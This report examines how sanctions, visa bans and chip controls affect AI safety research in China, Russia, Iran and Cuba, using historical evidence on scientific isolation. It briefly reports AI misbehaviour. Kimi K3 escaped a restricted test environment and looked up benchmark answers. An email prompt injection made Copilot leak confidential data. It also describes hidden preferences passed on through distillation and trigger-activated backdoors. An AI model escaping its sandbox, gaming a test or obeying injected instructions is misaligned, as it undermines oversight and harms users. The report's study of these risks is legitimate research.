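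Not everyone withdrew, and the organising committee that NeurIPS lists for 2026 includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. Lijun Wu, a Chinese research scientist, is on the committee even though he wrote that the episode had exposed a need for a fairer system of academic evaluation, and that Chinese researchers could not always tie their fate to rules that others had made.

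The main conference opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026, with smaller gatherings in Atlanta and Paris from 9 December. Attendance will be a poor measure of the boycott because researchers don't need a US visa for Sydney or Paris, so more Chinese researchers might travel this year even if fewer submitted papers. A raw count of Chinese papers is also misleading, because the total number of papers changes from year to year.

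China's share of accepted papers would be a better measure, especially if someone compared how it has changed since 2025 with changes at other large AI conferences that CAST had not boycotted. It would also help to compare universities and private AI companies within China, because university scientists depend much more on the kinds of grants and assessments that CAST can influence. If the boycott worked, the number of papers from universities should have fallen more than the number from companies. If papers from companies such as Huawei and SenseTime fell most, fear of being turned away again would be the more likely reason.

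## What do earlier breaks in scientific exchange show?

The recent breaks with Russia and China each had several causes, which makes their effects hard to attribute. Economists have learned more from three older events: the split between Allied and German science in the First World War, the Nazi expulsion of Jewish scientists, and the end of Soviet isolation. None involved modern sanctions, but each affected some fields much more than others, so the less affected fields give a rough idea of what would have happened otherwise.

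### Losing another country's research

When war broke out in 1914, scientists in the Allied countries lost touch with colleagues in Germany, Austria-Hungary and the other Central Powers. The break outlasted the fighting because Allied scientists organised a boycott that kept Germans and Austrians out of many international meetings until 1926. Harvard's librarians stamped each journal issue on arrival, and *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses the stamps to measure the delay. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war and about 500 days in 1917. Scientists also held only seven large international congresses between 1915 and 1918, compared with 443 between 1900 and 1914.

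Iaria and colleagues sorted the references in 35,126 papers by whether the cited work came from the author's own country, a friendly country or an enemy one. Citations to recent enemy research fell by 85% relative to citations to research from home. Part of that drop reflects a rise in home citations, so enemy citations themselves fell by less. The estimates imply that enemy research's share of recent references fell from about a quarter to about an eighth. Scientists kept citing enemy papers from before the war, so they were probably unaware of the newer ones rather than unwilling to cite them.

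To find out whether this hurt their work, the study compared scientists whose fields had relied on leading enemy research with scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from home. For example, before the war, 32% of the leading research that American biochemists cited came from enemy countries, mainly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. Both groups were in the same country during the war, so general disruption to university life should have affected them about equally. Estimates based on 8,734 scientists in many fields and countries imply that after 1914 the biochemists published 33% fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had followed the same path as the biologists'.

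Iaria and colleagues also measured new ideas by counting words that had never before appeared in the title of a scientific paper, such as "isotope" and "superconductor". Scientists who had relied on enemy research introduced fewer of these words, and fewer that later appeared in American patents. They also produced less work that earned a Nobel Prize nomination. The number of papers fell most among the most productive scientists. Output in the affected fields had not recovered relative to other fields by 1930, even though by 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as quickly as before.

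The results hold when the study excludes chemists, many of whom were developing weapons, and when it accounts for each country's war deaths. It is less clear whether the enemy's research mattered more than foreign research in general. Scientists who had relied on research from friendly foreign countries also seem to have published less, though their decline was about half as large as that of scientists who had relied on enemy research. In the main version of the analysis, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.136).

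An AI safety researcher in Tehran can read most new papers on the day they appear, as long as the internet works, so the 500-day delay has no modern equivalent. Applying the 33% figure to a field like this would be a mistake. But the boycott also cut scientists off from meetings, and Iaria and colleagues can't separate the effect of that loss from the effect of losing journals. They point out that the main difficulty with access today is working out which of the millions of papers published each year are important. Colleagues and mentors help a great deal with that, and a researcher who can't travel or join a fellowship has fewer of them.

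Soviet mathematics provides better evidence that being able to read a paper is not enough. American organisations had been translating Soviet journals into English since 1949, but Americans cited few Soviet papers until contact became easier around 1990. Borjas and Doran found in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012) that the share of American citations going to Soviet work then roughly tripled. Even Soviet papers from before the collapse received a 40% larger share of these citations than the earlier trend predicted. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, got help from a Soviet visitor after being stuck on one problem for 20 years and asking everyone in America who might be able to help.

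Soviet mathematicians often published their best work in books that nobody translated, which may explain some of the increase. But the older journal papers had been in print for years. A safety paper from Iran or Russia could similarly be overlooked, even though it is free online, if its authors never meet anyone in Berkeley.

Isolation also affected what Soviet mathematicians worked on. The state spent relatively little on fields that needed equipment, and Soviet researchers published far less in computer science than Americans did. Safety researchers who can't get advanced chips may likewise turn to theory or small models.

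### What the host countries gained

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors, and extended the dismissals to Austria in 1938. Of the 535 chemists at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts and 26 went on to work in the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) estimates that American inventors' patents increased by 31% in the émigrés' fields.

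The 31% is the additional increase in US patenting after 1933 in the émigrés' fields, compared with other fields of German chemistry. The émigrés held patents in 60 of the US patent office's categories. Other German chemists, but no émigrés, held patents in another 106. German chemistry was strong in both groups, so a general boom in the subjects Germans were good at would have raised patenting in both.

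The émigrés might still have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. To test for this, Moser and colleagues, in a 2013 draft of the study, used the categories in which the dismissed chemists had held patents before 1933. The chemists could not have picked those subjects with a forced move to America in mind. This method, known as an instrumental variable, gave a larger increase of 71%, possibly because prejudice kept émigrés out of the most promising fields. The chemical company DuPont, for example, turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. The evidence that patenting rose is stronger than the evidence on how much, because 31% and 71% are far apart and the effect shrinks most when the analysis allows for each category's earlier trend.

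Most of the increase came from inventors new to the émigrés' fields, most of whom had never held a patent in any of the 166 categories. Established American inventors did not become more productive. People who had invented something with an émigré kept patenting in these fields through the 1950s.

The arrival of Soviet mathematicians was much worse for the Americans already working in their fields. About 1,050 emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, 336 of them to the United States. After decades of separation, the two countries had very different specialities. Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. Americans who studied integral equations therefore faced many highly qualified new competitors, while statisticians faced few. Borjas and Doran scored how closely each American's earlier work matched the Soviet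 specialities, then compared how output changed after 1992 for those with high and low scores.

American mathematicians whose research overlapped heavily with Soviet work published less, and some moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing altogether. Borjas and Doran estimate the loss at 2.2 papers over 17 years, or about a third of the average American mathematician's output, but that compares someone with no overlap to someone with complete overlap, and few mathematicians are at either extreme. Among the ten most prolific Americans, the highest overlap score was 0.63 out of 1, which implies a loss of about 1.4 papers.

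The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the drop in the Americans' output, so the total hardly changed. Counting papers may miss part of the benefit, such as the solution to an old problem. But the influx hurt young Americans. Unemployment among new mathematics PhDs reached 12% in 1991, and the American Mathematical Society named the arrival of highly qualified immigrants as a leading cause. The émigrés' students did better over their careers than other students at the same universities, but students whose American supervisors worked on Soviet-style topics lost more than the émigrés' students gained.

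The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to. Mathematicians were competing for a limited number of university jobs and journal pages, whereas the number of patents is not fixed. Moser and colleagues counted new inventors as well as established ones.

AI safety has features of both. A fellowship in Berkeley has a set number of places, so in the short run an Iranian who gets one takes it from another applicant. Letting in more applicants would improve the choice of fellows but would not immediately produce more research. An experienced researcher who can train newcomers might add much more, if funders pay for the extra people. The field has been growing quickly, so the chemists are a reasonable precedent over ten years, though probably not over one or two.

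### What the countries of origin lost

About 9% of Soviet mathematicians left, a share that Russia would take more than a decade to lose at its estimated net rate since 2022. But their papers from 1978 to 1991 received roughly a third of the citations to Soviet mathematicians' work from that period in Borjas and Doran's data. The data include only citations made after 2000, by which time Western colleagues could more easily notice emigrants, so a third is probably too high. Even so, a headcount understates the loss when the best people are the most likely to leave.

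Fabian Waldinger, who co-wrote the wartime study and the study of émigré chemists, also studied the German universities that dismissed Jewish scientists. Doctoral students who lost their supervisors had worse careers, but colleagues who stayed did not become less productive. The departments still declined for years, mainly because they hired weaker scientists afterwards.

This is a serious concern for countries with only one or two AI safety groups. If a group's professor leaves, other computer scientists in the department can probably carry on with their own work, but the students lose the one person who could supervise them, and the university may have nobody suitable to hire. Free access to papers does little to solve either problem. Iaria and colleagues cite another of Waldinger's studies as showing that people matter more to scientific output than physical capital does, which offers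 some reassurance about losing access to equipment. But German scientists in the 1930s did not need thousands of advanced chips, so the finding is a weak guide to research on large models.

Emigrants can make up for some of the loss by connecting scientists at home with those abroad. Ding cites earlier research which found that scientists abroad gave colleagues at home access to new knowledge and resources, and that those who returned also reduced the effects of brain drain. The tripling of citations to Soviet papers is good evidence that knowledge travelled from the old country to the new one, but it is harder to show that much travelled back. Iranians abroad write many papers with colleagues in Iran, which proves that the two sides are in contact but doesn't show that the colleagues in Iran do better work as a result.

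US sanctions also make this kind of help harder to give. An Iranian in California can co-write a paper with a former student in Tehran, but might need a licence to teach a weekly online course on AI safety. The same person would not normally need one in Toronto, so emigrants in Canada may be able to help people at home more than those in the United States can. But emigrants can only help if some researchers stay, and in a country with five safety researchers, all of them might leave.

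### Does isolation make technology less safe?

Sanctions could make a country's technology more dangerous by leaving it with fewer specialists and less contact with foreign colleagues, but they also affect safety through the economy. McLean and Whang's *Do sanctions spell disaster?* (2020) compares sanctions to a recession, which has two opposite effects on industrial accidents. Companies use their plants less, so there are fewer chances for accidents. They also earn less and may cut safety spending, so the damage from accidents should increase.

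McLean and Whang conclude that sanctions increase accident damage in non-democracies and have no effect on it in democracies. Governments can prevent this increase by enforcing safety rules. McLean and Whang argue that democratic governments have a stronger reason to do so, because voters can more easily remove them from office.

Iran, Cuba, Russia and China all fall on the less democratic side of that line. But democracies also tend to be richer and to have more independent regulators and a freer press, any of which could keep factories safe when money is short. Countries under the heaviest sanctions are also often at war or in an economic crisis of their own making. The finding is a good reason to worry about safety in these countries, but it doesn't establish that elections explain the difference.

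A second study supports the idea that safety budgets shrink under sanctions. McLean and Whang (2021), in *Economic Sanctions and Government Spending Adjustments*, found that sanctioned governments spend less on disaster preparation, which is a low political priority, and that natural disasters then cause greater economic losses. Since sanctions do not cause natural disasters such as earthquakes, weaker preparation plausibly explains the larger losses.

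AI safety research could be easy to cut for the same reason, since its benefits are hard to see until something goes wrong. A company short of chips might use nearly all of them to train its next model and leave few for testing it. But the shortage may also lead the company to build fewer or weaker models, which lowers the risk, as idling a factory does. The accident research doesn't show which effect would be larger for AI.

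*Dying for Globalization?* proposes that international economic ties make major industrial accidents more likely by encouraging poor governance and breaches of safety rules, and examines this idea across 137 countries. If this is right, isolation removes one cause of accidents while adding others.

### Old aircraft in Iran and Russia

Civil aviation is the most familiar example of sanctions endangering the public. Iran has struggled to buy new aircraft and spare parts since the revolution. Its negotiators insisted that the 2015 nuclear deal oblige the United States to allow sales of passenger aircraft, Asia Times reports. The American Iranian Council's *Industry Spotlight* (2024) counts 217 plane crashes in Iran between 1960 and 2024, and more than 2,000 deaths between 1979 and 2023. It attributes some of the danger to sanctions, which make maintenance harder, and some to old Russian aircraft.

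These totals are very weak evidence about the effect of sanctions. The count of crashes begins 19 years before the revolution, and neither figure is adjusted for the number of flights. The death toll may also include people killed on aircraft that were in working order, such as all 176 people on the Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces shot down in January 2020.

The Washington Institute, an American think tank, came to nearly the opposite conclusion a few years after the nuclear deal. It found that Iranian airliners were 23 years old on average, but that sanctions had not seriously worsened their safety record, and deaths had fallen in line with the international trend. Sanctions may still have done harm, because Iranian flying might have become even safer with newer aircraft.

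Even where a missing part did contribute to a crash, US law might not have been the main obstacle to getting it. The United States has long considered licences for parts and services that would make Iranian airliners safer, and in another analysis the Washington Institute blames Tehran for repeatedly hesitating to apply. The Institute adds that the Iranian government also used its airlines for military purposes in the region, which gave Washington a reason to sanction some of them. This is a fair objection to blaming sanctions alone, but a case-by-case licence takes time, and a supplier may refuse to deal with Iran even when it could get one. A better test would compare accidents per flight in Iran with the rate for airlines elsewhere that fly equally old aircraft.

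Russia offers a quicker before-and-after comparison. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023) reports that civil aviation incidents doubled in 2023 despite fewer flights, and attributes the rise to a shortage of spare parts. This is stronger evidence than the Iranian totals, because a fall in flights should have reduced incidents. However, many incidents are malfunctions that hurt nobody, and Russia's safety record had been poor for years before the invasion.

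Iran's airlines have also remained part of an international safety system. In September 2024 the Iran Civil Aviation Authority issued its *National Aviation Safety Plan*, which aims to keep reducing deaths. The plan is available from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards. Common standards may be one reason such an old fleet has not become much deadlier, though the accident figures can't confirm it. AI has no equally well-established international standards, so developers in isolated countries depend more on having their own safety specialists.

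## Which restricted countries can still build advanced AI, and who works on its safety there?

Of the four countries, only China trains models that come within a few months of the best American ones, so it needs people who can find dangerous abilities before release. Developers in Russia, Iran and Cuba mostly adapt models that someone else trained, which takes far less money and computing power. Those countries need people who can check the models their developers download.

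### How far behind is China?

The strongest Chinese model with public weights is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot launched in October 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared it with American models on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. On 3 December Kimi scored 337, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier, so by this measure Moonshot was about three months behind.

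The lag depends on the comparison date, because it grows daily until the next Chinese release. It was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights, and 52 days on 23 October, when the model first appeared in Moonshot's apps. On a separate index, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranked the model fourth out of 215 that month.

Other comparisons cover open-weight models in general, and most of the best ones are Chinese. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capability index. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones.

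| Comparison | Models compared with the best closed ones | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, same day | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

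Private benchmarks probably give the more reliable figure, because a developer can train a model for a public test, deliberately or by accident. The three-month figure for Kimi may therefore be too favorable. Raschka also notes that companies may have had equally strong models before they released them.

### What the chip controls restrict

In October 2022 the United States set technical limits on the AI chips that companies may send to China without a licence. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that stayed within the limits, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used one of them, the H800, for its V3 and R1 models. The US government tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. When it later required a licence for another of these chips, the H20, Nvidia took a charge of several billion dollars on its unsold stock.

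The controls affect training most directly, because training a frontier model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that China had about 15% of the computing power in its dataset in March 2025 and the United States about 75%. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. It also records where the machines are rather than who uses them, and a Chinese company can rent chips in another country.

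*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes several other ways around the controls. Chinese companies stockpiled chips before new limits took effect, used subsidiaries that were not on the Entity List, and turned to black-market dealers. SenseTime and the speech-recognition company iFlytek, both on the list, reportedly rented restricted chips through a cloud provider. The remote-access rule that the Commerce Department announced in November 2026 targets such rentals.

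A safety group inspecting an existing model needs far fewer chips than a company training one, but it may still need more than a university owns. Kimi K3, the model on which K3.1 Pro is based, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes and fill the memory of about 30 H20 chips, or four eight-chip servers. The H20 suits this work quite well because, although it is slow at arithmetic, it has 96 gigabytes of memory, more than the standard version of Nvidia's much faster H100. The controls are therefore a smaller obstacle to inspecting an existing model than to training the next one.

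Chinese professors would probably be short of chips even without export controls. In Pilz and colleagues' worldwide data, companies' share of computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and Gupta and colleagues report that American academics also struggle to get H100s. But export controls can make the shortage worse, since universities have to compete for a limited supply with companies that can pay more.

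### Did the controls slow China or spur efficiency?

Chinese developers have described the controls as a serious constraint. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. A chip shortage also limits how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve. Comparisons of each country's best model don't measure either of these limits.

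Gupta and colleagues argue that the controls are futile because better software makes up for weaker hardware. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent trained on H20 chips and released in November 2024. Tencent used a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the model for each piece of text. It also stored numbers at lower precision and split the model across many chips.

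Hunyuan-Large is good evidence that a company can train a competitive open model on permitted chips, but it doesn't show that the controls led to new methods. The number format came from Google and the software for splitting the model came from Microsoft, so American companies could use both. Gupta and colleagues also understate Tencent's handicap. They put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic the figure is closer to 15%.

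Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often programmers copied, or "forked," code repositories for language models. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks per repository rose by 0.143 among Chinese developers (about one extra fork every seven weeks) and by 0.012 among Americans (about one every 83 weeks). After 2022, Chinese researchers also gave relatively more attention to compressing models and to running and adapting them with little computing power.

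Jin and colleagues present these as associations and do not claim that the controls caused them. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, less than two months after the October 2022 controls, would have increased interest in language models anyway, and China's government had promoted open-source software for years. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise attributes the direction of Chinese AI to both industry constraints and government policy.

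The gap at release has not widened as the controls have tightened. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and K3.1 Pro was 64. Amazon can buy any chip it likes, yet Ergo was 175 days behind, so the lag doesn't depend on chips alone. But a narrow gap doesn't prove that Chinese companies became more efficient. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). If the accusation is true, Kimi's success is partly due to evading the controls. Training on the outputs of American models, which Anthropic cites as a reason for excluding Chinese companies, could also narrow the gap.

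The controls have probably made Chinese AI more expensive and limited how much of it companies can run, without keeping China far behind the frontier. They may also have affected safety research by encouraging cheaper ways to run and adapt large models. These methods help university groups study the models, but they also help anyone who wants to remove the safeguards.

### Moonshot's attempt to limit hacking

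Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the skill to security material in the general data and to a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It took the unusual precaution of removing both, while keeping the ordinary coding tasks.

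Moonshot then tested versions trained with and without the security material. For each task, the model received the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to take control of the program with the usual defences switched on. The version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81%.

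The cut doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still scored 81%. Kimi K3 had scored 33.3% on the same test, so the cut cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since then. Anyone who downloads the weights can also try to train the missing skills back in.

Moonshot had the fairly modest goal of not advancing what freely available models can do. On its internal test, which outsiders cannot repeat, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. The released Kimi scored below that and the full version would have scored above it, so the removal met the goal.

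NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes joint testing of the earlier model by Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). That gap is reassuring only about K3, because the next version improved substantially within a few months in Moonshot's own test. K3 had also caused concern by breaking out of a restricted test environment and looking up a benchmark's answers online, Constantin reports.

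### What other Chinese developers do

Few Chinese companies publish this much about a model's risks. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. China Economic Review (2026) reports, in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, that SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 specific models, and that only nine of those had results by launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

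These figures are strong evidence that disclosure is rare, but weaker evidence about testing, since companies may test in private. They also count a small variant the same as a flagship model, and many of the releases came out before anyone expected such reports. The same count for American companies would show how much Chinese companies differ from them.

AI safety work in China showed signs of increasing in 2026. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows this work, covered a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek's work on stopping AI agents from cheating on their tasks. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that Chinese companies now find it harder to treat safety as a minor concern.

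Despite more effort, models have not become safer in every respect. In May, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, had stagnated. By August, Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

### China's safety researchers

Chinese safety research has grown quickly. Concordia AI's July 2026 survey counted 57 papers on frontier safety in April, up from about 36 in June 2025, as reported in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). In early 2024, *The State of AI Safety in China* found nearly 15 a month. The number of key research groups rose from 11 to 28 between the two surveys.

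The longer trend is more convincing than the rise from 36 to 57, which compares only two months. Researchers often finish papers just before conference deadlines, and the NeurIPS deadline is in May, so April may be busier than June. Neither survey includes a headcount, but the output is too large to come only from the 45 people on McAleese's list.

Twenty of the 28 groups are at universities. Shanghai AI Lab, which is not a university, helped write about one in ten of the papers. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a national group on AI safety standards. *AI Safety in China #26* lists the group's vice-chairs, who come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute and other state bodies. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called on it to anticipate frontier risks and explore mutual recognition of test results with other countries.

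Other state-backed bodies test models or connect researchers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated institute, invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). In July, officials also began building a safety benchmark for large models, which covers data leaks, false answers and other problems more ordinary than loss of control (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The China AI Safety and Development Association, which began in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

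### Using a model without training it

Open-weight models let a country use advanced AI that it could never train itself. Training Kimi K3.1 Pro took a large company with many chips, but a ministry or bank can run the finished model on a few servers. It can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, on local text. US chip controls do little to prevent this, because the model comes from China and needs comparatively few chips to run.

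The developer's safety tests cover the model as released, mostly in the languages the developer cares about. A user abroad may train it further in Persian or Russian, connect it to email and databases, and replace the original filters. Each change can introduce a fault the developer never tested for. The developer also can't recall the model if someone finds a flaw later, so testing and monitoring fall to whoever deploys it.

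A sound model can still be part of an unsafe system. T-invariant's *Chronicle of the Persecution of Scientists No. 32* (2026) gives an example from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a company's email and documents. The security company Aim Security showed that an ordinary-looking email could make Copilot send confidential data to an attacker without the victim clicking on anything. Inspecting the model alone would not have prevented that. An Iranian or Cuban organisation with a downloaded model needs staff who can find this kind of weakness, but doesn't need anyone who can train a frontier model.

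### Russia's models and Chinese foundations

Sber, a state-controlled bank, and Yandex, an internet company, are Russia's main developers of language models. In November 2025 Sber published the weights of GigaChat 3 Ultra, a model with 702 billion parameters that it said it had trained from scratch. For YandexGPT 5 Pro in February 2025, Yandex had instead started from the weights of a Qwen model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Both models are more than a year old, so they are a poor guide to the companies' best work today.

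Raschka's comparison gives a rough limit on how close Russia can be to the frontier. Kimi leads all open-weight models on the index, so a Russian product based on a Chinese open model probably starts at least three months behind the best American systems. Local training may improve the product's Russian but not its reasoning.

Russia's access to computing power is much worse than China's. Yandex's largest known supercomputer, Chervonenkis, dates from 2021 and has 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips. By March 2025, the American company xAI had a system with 200,000 newer chips. Export controls have barred Russian companies from buying such chips since 2022. According to T-invariant, the industry is moving towards combining Chinese Huawei chips with open models such as Qwen or DeepSeek, adding extra training in Russian and filters that block politically unwelcome answers. Running Qwen costs tens of times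 less than running Western equivalents.

### Can a model inherit hidden preferences?

T-invariant warns that Russian models could inherit hidden preferences from Chinese ones through distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. As evidence, it cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it produce data that never mentioned owls, such as lists of numbers. A student trained on that data also came to prefer owls. The preference passed through statistical patterns that a person reading the data would not notice.

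The student and teacher in that experiment had the same architecture, and the effect largely disappeared when they started from different base models. The warning therefore applies best to a Russian company that starts from Qwen and then trains it on Qwen's outputs. A model that Sber trained from scratch would be much less likely to pick up a hidden preference this way, though it could still copy opinions stated openly in Qwen's outputs. A company that fine-tunes Qwen can inherit its preferences without distillation, because they are already in the weights.

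A developer could also deliberately train a model to write insecure code only when a rare trigger phrase appears in the prompt. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the phrase. DeepSeek publishes its weights but not its training data, where evidence of a trigger would be easiest to find.

T-invariant's conclusion that no method can detect inherited preferences is too strong as a general claim about hidden behaviour. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, three of four teams uncovered a hidden goal that colleagues had trained into a model. But those three teams could examine both the model's weights and its training data, and the fourth team, which had neither, failed. Russian inspectors would have a Chinese model's weights but probably not its training data.

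The FSB and FSTEC, the agency that protects state information systems, are responsible for the inspection. Under Russia's planned AI law, they would certify models for a register of "trusted" systems, and public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure would have to choose their models from it. T-invariant expects this to create only an appearance of control, partly because Russian officials are reluctant to question a friendly country. The concern is reasonable, but certification could still catch simpler faults, such as software that sends data abroad.

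Russia also has researchers who work on secure AI. The Ivannikov Institute for System Programming in Moscow has had a centre for "trusted" AI since 2021, which checks widely used machine-learning software for vulnerabilities and studies attacks on models. In 2024 the institute and the state's Academy of Cryptography helped found a national consortium on AI security. Their work overlaps with AI safety on tampering and hidden triggers, but has less to do with whether a model deceives its own developers. Russia has probably produced only about 50 conference papers on AI safety as a whole.

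### Iran and Cuba

Iran has more AI expertise than its models suggest. *US Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Vladimirov and Sheresheva) compared countries' publications using data from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. It found that Iran held notable positions in language processing, machine learning, AI algorithms and hardware accelerators, while Russia ranked comparatively low. It attributes part of Russia's low rank to limits on international publishing since the war. The data predate the 2026 bombing of Iranian universities, and a strong publication record does not give a country the chips to train a large model.

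The best-documented Iranian language models are small adaptations of American ones. PersianMind, from the University of Tehran, and Dorna, from the Iranian company Part, both came out in 2024 and build on Meta's Llama models. Dorna has eight billion parameters, about 1/350 as many as Kimi K3. Models this size are useful for Persian text but far from the frontier. The Iranian government presented a prototype of a national AI platform in March 2025.

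An Iranian company would probably get a far more capable system by downloading Kimi than by building its own. The embargo forbids Americans to sell the company chips to run it, so it would have to use Chinese hardware, older equipment or smuggled chips. The April strike on Sharif's computing centre has made large machines even scarcer for academics. McAleese's list includes no Iranian organisation, so anyone who works on AI safety in Iran is probably in an ordinary computer science department.

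Cuba's efforts are smaller still. The University of Havana's AI group has adapted Salamandra, an open Spanish model with two billion parameters, to Cuban Spanish and named the result Cecilia. A model that size can run on one ordinary graphics card, which suits a country with little hardware and frequent power cuts. Cuba is also absent from McAleese's list, but the group that built Cecilia has the kind of skills needed to test an imported model. The country's safety capacity may therefore depend largely on whether a few people at one university choose to do such testing.

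### Are safety staff scarcer than capability staff?

Safety researchers are scarcer than people who build AI almost everywhere, including at the American companies. The effect of sanctions on this imbalance depends on the restriction. Chip controls should reduce it, if anything, because they limit training the most, but losing fellowships, grants and access to American models should increase it.

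In China, domestic conditions seem to affect safety research more than sanctions do. Monthly safety papers almost quadrupled between early 2024 and April 2026, while the United States was tightening its chip controls and expanding its restricted-party lists. Output might have grown even faster without those restrictions, but the lack of independent jobs is a more immediate problem. Nick Corvino, an essayist on Chinese AI, wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers had "basically no money" and few established full-time roles.

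Chinese philanthropy could in principle pay for more of this work. EconoTimes cites an estimate that Chinese charities received 151 billion yuan in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research, but nobody has published how much reached AI safety. Chinese law also restricts foreign funding. An overseas foundation must register an office or work through a Chinese partner, and money for a temporary project must pass through the partner's bank account. Lifting US sanctions would not remove these requirements.

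Official priorities probably add to the shortage. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested had inadequate safeguards against misuse for hacking. A young researcher who wants a secure job therefore has good reason to choose cybersecurity or content safety over the study of deceptive models.

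Russia also prioritises information security, and the agencies in charge are security services. Sanctions have worsened the shortage of AI safety researchers by cutting people in Russia off from American grants and models, but war and repression also drove away many computer scientists who might have entered the field. Those losses affected AI developers too, but Sber and Yandex can pay people to build products, while a researcher who studies whether those products deceive their users has no obvious Russian employer.

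Sanctions are a more plausible cause in Iran, which has many machine-learning researchers but no well-known safety organisation. The embargo and the US entry ban cut these researchers off from the main funders and training programmes in AI safety. However, the Iranian government could fund a small safety group without foreign help, and some unsanctioned countries with good computer science departments also lack such groups. In Cuba, it hardly makes sense to compare AI development with safety work, because largely the same few people could build an advanced model or test one.

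## Do the exclusions split safety norms?

Safety norms are shared expectations about testing, disclosure and limits in AI development, whether or not they are law. If sanctions and export controls had split these norms, the restricted countries and the West would belong to different international bodies, run different tests and define harm differently. Their researchers would also rarely co-author papers or cite one another. Membership is the easiest of these signs to check, because most of the bodies publish member lists.

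### Who takes part in what

| Body | China | Russia | Iran | Cuba | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, advisory panel, 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | Not listed, but was in 2025 |
| International network of AI safety institutes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bletchley summit declaration, 2023 | Signed | No | No | No | Signed |
| New Delhi summit declaration, 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
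| UN scientific panel on AI | Two experts | One expert | One expert | None | Two experts, but the government voted against |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Yes | None known | None known | None known | Yes |
| BRICS AI Alliance Network | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

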